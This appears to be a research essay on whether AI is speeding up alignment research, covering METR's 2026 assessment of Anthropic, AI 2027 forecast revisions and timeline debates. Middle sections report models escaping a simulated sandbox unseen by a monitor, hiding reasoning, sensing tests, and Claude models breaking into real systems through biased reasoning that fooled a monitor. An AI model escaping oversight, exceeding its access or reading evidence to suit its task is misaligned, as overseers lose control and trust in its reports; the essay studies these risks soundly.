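Anthropic hopes that better methods for weak models to supervise strong ones could eventually train AI to evaluate vaguer research. To check whether this works, people need another way of knowing the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether the methods help non-experts reach experts' answers on questions that only experts can judge. Until someone does this successfully, the 2026 results are evidence of an early speedup only for the part of alignment research that people can score.

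### Does safety research speed itself up?

Carlsmith thinks safety has a feedback loop of its own, because safety progress lets people use more capable AI for further safety work. In an online exchange, one critic denied that this loop resembles the one in capabilities research and expected each advance in capabilities to leave safety further behind.

A small piece of mathematics helps to show what they disagree about. Lermen models AI's research capability, C, as growing in proportion to itself:

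dC/dt = kC

Suppose that AI contributes to alignment knowledge, A, in the same way, so that dA/dt = mC. Dividing this equation by the first gives dA/dC = m/k, so each added unit of capability comes with the same amount of alignment knowledge, however fast AI improves. In this model, alignment research speeds up only because capabilities grow, and the amount of alignment knowledge gained per unit of capability rises only if people raise m or lower k. They could raise m by giving alignment more of the AI's labour or by building better tests.

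Carlsmith's loop requires people to hold back AI until they can use it safely, an assumption the model leaves out. Under that assumption, safety progress determines how much capability anyone can use. If companies use their best AI regardless, safety progress doesn't limit the capability they use, and the critic is right.

The critic's opponent in the exchange argued that alignment research might not need to gain on capabilities research. In this scenario, AIs are already aligned and are better than top experts, though not vastly better, at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital research. A company might have the equivalent of three million workers, a figure that already accounts for the AIs thinking 50 times faster than people. If it gave 20% of their effort to alignment, they would do about as much work in two months as 10,000 top experts do in eight years.

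The critic replied that this assumes those first AIs have already been aligned, which is the hardest step. The opponent partly accepted this, and put the chance that AIs at this level would scheme at about 40% if nobody worked specifically to prevent it. They still disagree, mostly about whether methods like today's can align the first AI capable of expert alignment research.

### A one-year lag in a two-year period

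Suppose a forecaster expects the useful period to begin when AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold, and to last two years. If alignment research reaches the same speedup a year later, and for simplicity gets no help from AI before then, the useful period is really only one year long. Over the two years, alignment research makes 11 years of progress, one in the first year and ten in the second, while capabilities research makes 20.

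The same lag does more damage if the period is shorter.

| Length the forecaster expects | Real useful period | Alignment progress | Capabilities progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 years | 21 years' worth | 30 years' worth |
| 2 years | 1 year | 11 | 20 |
| 18 months | 6 months | 6 | 15 |
| 1 year | None | 1 | 10 |

A partial speedup during the lag helps only a little. If AI tripled the pace of alignment research in the first year, the two-year total would rise from 11 to 13.

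The lag might be shorter than a year, because AI that improves faster would also become useful for alignment sooner. But it would become dangerous sooner too. If both happened twice as fast, the lag and the useful period would each last six months. With the same tenfold speedup during the useful period, that year would allow 5.5 years' worth of alignment work.

Shortening the lag by itself helps much more. For each month that people cut from it, alignment research runs at ten times its normal speed for a month, which adds nine months of work. People could shorten the lag by building benchmarks for safety research and writing detailed research proposals before AI can use them.

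## Do measurements from 2026 show that the period has begun?

The useful period has probably begun, judging by measurements at Anthropic. However, these measurements cover capabilities research, and nobody has measured alignment research in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Other evidence from the same autumn, on monitoring and models that broke into real systems, is relevant to how soon the period might end.

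### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data included results for unreleased models, but METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

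The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the 1.4: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall conclusion is "around twice", but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

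The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Adding them raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 and rules out the reading that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could support that reading.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues use. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

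Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it said this information could speed up other AI developers. The redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but readers can't verify that. Even the full evidence wouldn't settle everything, because METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

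Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no other payment. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The result covers well-specified tasks, the part of research where AI is strongest. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Bot Mutiny reports that researchers saw "signs of life". So people still do essential work, as they would early in the useful period.

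METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. Alignment researchers at Anthropic presumably use the same models as their coworkers, and the experiments by Chen and colleagues show that AI can search for alignment methods once people supply a way to score them. So AI is probably also speeding up the easily scored part of alignment research substantially. It is unknown how much of the extra labour goes to this work.

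### How much faster researchers must be working

The day after the assessment came out, Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her first step separates algorithms from training compute, the two factors in effective compute, whose growth rates add up. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then:

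overall speed = 1/2 + 1/2 × speed of algorithmic progress

For the overall speed to double, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If they used to provide two-thirds of the growth, they only have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step separates labour from experiment compute, and Cotra assumes that the two matter equally. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour.

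Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. If algorithms improve three times as fast for six months, researchers use up 18 months' worth of the easier ideas while the company hires only six months' worth of new staff, and AI has to make up the difference. She thinks the uplift may need to be about ten several months into the acceleration, though she says substantially more or less is plausible.

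A tenfold uplift increases output more than having ten times as many researchers, because a team of ten does less than ten times the work of one person. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speedup.

Staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which fits her estimate surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and Greenblatt had already disputed an earlier report of this kind. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, he thought it very unlikely that AI was giving Anthropic a fourfold uplift. He may have been too sceptical, since he had also expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

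Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

### Which assumptions could fail

Cotra's answer depends on how important experiments are. The table shows how much labour each speedup in algorithmic progress would require under different weights for labour. These figures don't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

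| Weight on labour | Algorithms twice as fast | Algorithms three times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 times the labour | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| One-third (Ho and Whitfill) | 8 | 27 |

Under the assumptions in Greenblatt's earlier breakdown of capability levels, scarce compute removes only about a quarter of the gain in software, so the same evidence implied that labour was only about 3.3 times as productive.

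Squaring also magnifies any error in METR's measurement. With equal weights throughout, METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to about four to 21 times the labour. The figure of 1.4 from all developers' models corresponds to only about three times.

The calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can run more experiments without speeding up the growth of its main training runs. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made researchers more productive, since extra ideas are of little use if nobody can test them. Counting such an expansion brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In the extreme case where research compute rose as much as labour, making algorithms three times as fast would require three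 times the labour instead of nine. This argument relies on incentives, and Anthropic hasn't published figures that would confirm it.

Some of the progress may have come more easily than before. Davidson gives reinforcement learning as an example of a method that sped up progress without a matching rise in research effort. In that case, less uplift from AI would be needed to explain the progress.

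The benchmarks are a further weakness. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily to its own internal benchmarks. It also suggests that Mythos may have jumped ahead because it was larger than its predecessors, in which case progress could fall back towards the old pace. METR's confidence about training compute counts against the explanation based on model size, but METR agrees that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that further improvement hardly shows.

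A tenfold uplift would affect how long the period lasts. Greenblatt's early-2025 forecast gave a median start of 2030 and put AI capable of takeover two years after tenfold labour. If Cotra is right, Anthropic reached that level in autumn 2026. She also notes that if each gain in speed brings the next one sooner, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In her 2025 interview, the 12 months began only when AI had almost fully automated research.

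It is much less certain whether the gains compound. Davidson thinks the acceleration rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster. Shortages of compute could still slow progress later. If Tadepalli is right that research compute also grew faster, the acceleration is weaker evidence against even those views. Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an accelerating feedback loop.

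### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's paraphrase, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest pace it has sustained without much AI help, and AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

In early November, Anthropic said in a filing to prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, because METR found a doubling and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The threshold's wording supports her view, since it requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause. An estimate of 1.9 with no obvious bottleneck ahead comes very close to meeting the first condition.

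This is still debatable, because METR compares the past year with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic had a faster stretch within those 19 months, the ratio would be lower. And if more than half of the acceleration came from research compute, as Tadepalli argues, the second condition would be harder to meet.

Anthropic's public statements were more conservative than its private estimates. Its August risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the speedup exceeded two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the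 private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The company did say publicly that it had become less confident because its most concrete tests were saturating (Benzinga, 2026).

METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So Anthropic's AI may have reached this marker of the useful period's start almost four months before the public learned of it.

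### Can people still tell what the models are doing?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported on 2 December that AI systems are getting harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The monitor is usually a second AI that reads the first one's actions and written reasoning.

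*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that by December many of the properties that make AI monitorable were weakening. AISI had warned of this in May, in a report that drew on 25 expert interviews, but some of the properties were weakening faster than it had anticipated.

One such property is that models have to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Greenblatt's idea of ruling out scheming with AI that can hardly think except in readable words now looks harder to carry out, although solving a mathematics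 problem silently isn't the same as planning sabotage silently.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, but this remains difficult when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models omit content without being told to.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of them. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.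 People with stronger sandboxes may therefore still be able to manage such a model, but those with weak ones are closer to the end of the useful period than they were a year ago.

Test awareness makes these measurements harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an evaluation in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. Good results are therefore weaker evidence that the model can be trusted. But its suspicion doesn't show that it is hiding anything, since it might have behaved the same way without suspecting a test. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

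### Models that broke into real systems

A model that assumes it is in a test can also do real damage. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left them connected.

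In July the company said the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote, and identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Claude Mythos 5. Researchers reran the model from points within the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. It became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that were shown pieces of the same evidence in isolation were much more likely to recognise a real system.

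This kind of failure could matter for alignment research even if no AI is scheming. A model that favours interpretations of evidence that let it finish its task might do the same with experimental results, and report that a safety method works because that completes the assignment. The incidents don't show this happening in research, but it would be hard to catch there because the model's explanation would sound sincere. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

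However, Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between copies and no aim beyond the assigned exercise. These were failures of judgement on a task people had set, with the usual safeguards off, and they don't amount to AI defeating human control. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour in tests.

In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better but were still willing about 30% of the time. Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training reduces biased reasoning, but couldn't identify a single root cause.

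AISI had an incident of its own, in which agents acted against real people during a security test. It paused its riskiest evaluations and resumed most of its testing within about two months, after adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Such measures can raise the upper edge of the useful period if people notice the problem in time. At Anthropic, pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August, a seven-month delay that is longer than the whole useful period in the *AI 2027* scenario.

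## How have the AI 2027 authors revised their dates?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By November 2026 they and their coauthors at the AI Futures Project all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, the year one appears in *AI 2027*. This brought Kokotajlo nearly back to his earlier forecast. His median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026.

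| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Automated coder | December 2025 to January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | 2030 or later |
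| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

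(Some of these dates are inferences. In April 2026 the team said only that its medians for top-expert-dominating AI had moved about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's August date for the superhuman AI researcher follows from his date for the automated coder, since the researcher must also be able to do all the coding.)

Brendan Halstead, who made a first forecast in August 2026, had a median of January 2029 for the automated coder.

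### Changes of definition

The April 2025 forecasts were for a superhuman coder, which had to match a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times faster. In December, the authors replaced it with the automated coder, an easier milestone. That change alone would have made their dates earlier, but the dates became about two years later, so the table understates how much the authors changed their minds in 2025.

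In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, they hadn't agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so a little of the August shift may come from this assumption.

Readers sometimes confused one author's views with the other's. When one reader described the December change as a move from 2027 to 2031, Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the AI Futures Project post that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

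### Why the December 2025 model moved coding later

The AI Futures Model simulates a company's progress in three stages. The first ends with an automated coder. Like the April 2025 model, the new model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizons, but it accounts more carefully for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research. The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, and its length depends mostly on how quickly AI acquires research taste, or judgment about experiments. In the third stage, AI that has fully automated its own research improves towards superintelligence.

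With every input set to its median, the team's earlier time-horizon model gave January 2027 as the arrival date for the superhuman coder, and the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of time horizons and other inputs | 1 year |
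| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The delay is only a little over three years compared with the version of the old model in which time horizons grow exponentially. That version gave a date of September 2028.

The two-year item corrects two mistakes. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software improved twice as fast for as long as the help lasted, even though ideas get harder to find. The old model also overestimated how much partial automation speeds up research. For example, if a superhuman coder made research five times faster, AI halfway to that level made it about 2.2 times faster. That speedup is much smaller in the new model. About half of this second change came from fixing a bug, and the rest from choosing a more pessimistic method.

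Very little of the delay, about 0.6 years, came from slower progress than expected on METR's 80% time horizon. Most of the rest came from better modelling.

Kokotajlo wasn't comfortable with the result. He expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, but a year or two later than in the scenario, and felt that an automated coder couldn't be more than five years away. But he thought his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model. He also knew that the date depended heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. With his other settings unchanged, exponential growth would have moved the date for an automated coder to 2034, or to 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months.

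Takeoff is also slower in the new model. In the median case, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speedup of research would take 20% longer than the last. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, that is an *r* of about 0.8, compared with 1.56 and 2.77 in the team's earlier takeoff model. After looking at how quickly AI passed through the human range on various skills, the team concluded that research taste would improve more slowly than they had assumed. They were very uncertain, and the doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations. Growth in computing power, which the earlier model left out, speeds takeoff up.

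### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the quantities in the scenario were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the scenario's 2027 takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in training compute and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

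The 65% combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue had reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, whereas the scenario had predicted a rise from 72% to 85%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at 66% of the pace in the team's published graph, which contained an error. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%, though the team considered this a worse guide.

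More data raised the estimate to about 75% by July, and Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90% in August.

A slower pace would lengthen the useful period as well as delay it. If everything in the scenario slowed down equally, the six-month period would last about nine months at 65% of the scenario's pace, or eight at 75%. But that is a big assumption, because the period's length depends most on how much AI speeds up research. In February this speedup was behind the scenario, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

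### April and August 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon test that showed a faster trend, and recent models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

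Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he requires of an automated coder from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change would bring the date forward by about six months, or by less if the doublings speed up. So part of the revision comes from a new judgment about how good an automated coder has to be.

The same judgment explains most of the gap between the two authors' forecasts. Lifland estimated the required horizon at 125 years. In a comment on the update on the AI Futures Project blog, he wrote that replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time with his own moved the automated coder from June to October 2028, and that replacing the required horizon as well moved it to December 2029, almost exactly the date his own settings gave.

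A reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether the team's forecast of top-expert-dominating AI meant they expected a 50% chance that by July 2029 AI could design and program a winning robot for a university competition, if people did the physical work. The reply was yes.

By August the team had found a measure it liked better than time horizons, which was coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so Lifland and colleagues assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The time remaining is then:

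5 months × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of May 2028. Raising the threshold for an automated coder from 20 to 40 adds only about five months. The date depends more on the doubling time, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested was about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. That would bring the date forward to November 2027. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study, which probably underestimated the uplift, put it at 1.2 at most, but starting from 1.2 delays the automated coder by only about a year.

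The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level the authors would expect once it had automated coding. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The methods were not fully independent, since he chose the inputs for each, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

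Poor judgment and misalignment already limit how useful AI is for coding. Halstead suggested they could become the main obstacle to an automated coder if judgment and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill. Companies would then have a commercial reason to work on at least the visible kinds of misalignment before the later milestones arrive.

### November 2026

METR's report on Anthropic appeared less than three months after the August update. Lifland and colleagues infer from it a 1.7-fold AI-driven speedup, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, the chance of such a large speedup by November had been less than 4%.

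When a result is this unlikely, either the model or the measurement is wrong. If AI accounts for the same share of the extra speed across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace, then AI's contribution is between 1.24 and 2.6. At the low end, the revision would need to be much smaller.

The team didn't rely on its model alone. It also tried several simpler ways of forecasting the superhuman AI researcher.

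| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of their labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
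| Davidson's toy model, if a software-only singularity is possible | Sometime in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The first method gives July or September, depending on how it handles uncertainty about the inputs. The second gives December if researchers' reports of their uplift are accurate, and July if AI was hardly helping a year earlier. Neither the labour reports nor Anthropic's automation figures account for AI speeding up its own development, so the true dates could be earlier, though the labour reports may also be inflated. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks because several depend on data from one company.

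The team got the February date by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI's speedup in November matches METR's estimate. Few futures did, so the result depends heavily on the model's most extreme settings. In the futures they kept, AI tends to have better research taste, typically matching a median researcher's by September 2026. When the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November is slower than in most of those futures.

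Each author expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the chances they gave of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He agrees with the direction of the revision but thinks people should have made much of that revision months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting faster progress.

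Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in their model's inputs and structure but reached no strong conclusion. One of the main causes they suspect involves coding by AI that is just short of an automated coder.

That would fit the model's history. The largest change in December 2025 lowered the model's estimate of AI's effect on research before it fully automates coding, and METR found a larger effect at this stage than the model allowed for. The correction for ideas getting harder to find may still be right, but the more pessimistic view of partial automation now looks like a mistake. Kokotajlo's intuitions now look better than the model he deferred to.

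### Did the period get shorter as the dates moved?

Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for both the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI moved earlier by about a year and a half. The gap between the two milestones stayed at about one year for Kokotajlo and roughly three for Lifland, so on these forecasts alignment researchers would have to start sooner but would have about as long to work.

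Those gaps come from subtracting medians, which can mislead. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo also directly estimated the time from full coding automation to superintelligence, with medians of about two years for Lifland and one for Kokotajlo. Lifland's estimate is shorter than the three years that subtraction gives for reaching the earlier milestone, even though it covers the whole period to superintelligence.

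The length of takeoff depends mainly on how quickly AI improves at research taste. Kokotajlo's estimate of this rate was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Lifland explained on the AI Futures Project blog that putting his figure into Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. Two forecasters could therefore agree on when AI will automate coding and still disagree by nine months about how soon superintelligence will follow.

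In August the dates moved earlier, while the model's takeoff became somewhat slower. Lifland and colleagues had added the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which they previously left out. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also gave a 25% chance that going from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI can't take less than six months, to allow for unknown steps that can't happen in parallel.

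The November forecasts put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, which suggests that in many of the futures the authors consider, it follows the superhuman AI researcher by less than a year. METR's report is weak evidence for this step. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that the report measures progress towards automating AI research, while people who expect a long delay after that usually attribute it to something else, such as the time needed to collect data in other fields.

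METR's finding also means that AI was already giving substantial help earlier than the model had expected, so the start of the useful period moved as well as the end. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would arrive two to fourteen months after METR finished its work at Anthropic at the end of October 2026.

### A proposal to add a decade

The authors want a deliberate slowdown, although their forecasts since August 2026 assume there won't be one. In November they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and would probably use a misaligned one to build its successors.

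The AI Futures Project had published a plan for such an agreement on 9 July 2026, with Ryan Greenblatt among its six authors. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China verify that neither is running an intelligence explosion. Under the deal, AI research continues in public, at a more ordinary pace. The countries pause at top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, but they can extend the pause indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

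A slowdown creates its own danger because the world keeps building chips during it. If the deal collapsed, countries would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, and the remaining useful period would be shorter than if they had never stopped. Under Plan A, countries would therefore destroy the data centres built since the deal.

In an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo explained why he wants so much time. Because a scheming AI would hide its failures, developers can't fix each one as it appears. He expects they will have to stop and redo work several times on the way to superintelligence. He now thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, compared with about three months in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

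He doubts that even a decade would be enough for people working without AI help. If they first built a billion aligned AI researchers that were about as capable as humans but thought 100 times faster, he finds it plausible that the AIs could finish the job in a few years. The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

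## Why do other researchers expect a longer period, a shorter one, or none?

Kokotajlo gives better than even odds that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 20%, and his median forecast for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed them together in November and found that they agreed on more than he had expected, including that even Erdil's odds are high enough for the world to need a workable plan.

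Erdil doesn't forecast this period himself, but his median implies that it would last more than 13 years if it has already begun and continues until full automation. That is probably too long, because AI might be able to defeat human control before it can do every job. His 20% estimate also implies a real chance that the period ends within about two years.

### Fixed chips and fixed data

Erdil says he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about the software-only singularity, which would require AI research to keep accelerating without more chips and with roughly the same supply of data that AI didn't generate. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

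Researchers dispute whether a shortage of chips would prevent this, and a lack of data may be a separate obstacle. However fast a million AI researchers can think, they can't learn how a hospital works without information from it. Tadepalli finds such an obstacle plausible but hasn't studied it closely. If it exists, the useful period could continue well past the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher. People would then have AI that was superb at machine learning but mediocre at much else. That would be very good for alignment research, as long as the AI wasn't good enough at hacking to escape.

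Kokotajlo replies that AI's inefficient use of data is one of the limitations that faster research would remove. People learn from far less data than AI does, so better methods must be possible, but that doesn't show automated researchers would find them within months.

Erdil expects AI to keep improving. He thinks that in 2027 it will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he thinks full automation is a long way beyond this.

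### People between the tasks

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as people and organisations learn to use it, and they object to treating it as a separate species. One piece of Narayanan's evidence for slow adoption is that, before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and 7% of paying ones used its reasoning models on a given day. According to O'Reilly, he didn't expect AI that improves itself to be an exception.

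Their view includes no date for the end of the useful period and hardly needs one, because AI would gradually become more helpful to alignment researchers and people would adjust their controls as it did. Narayanan (2026) added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, calling the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

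Narayanan explained in September why he doesn't think an intelligence explosion is close. Anthropic had published a chart of how far it had automated its research, and some readers took it as a sign that one was approaching. He replied that handing a task to AI isn't the same as automating it, and that automating every task isn't the same as automating the whole process, let alone speeding up progress or starting an explosion.

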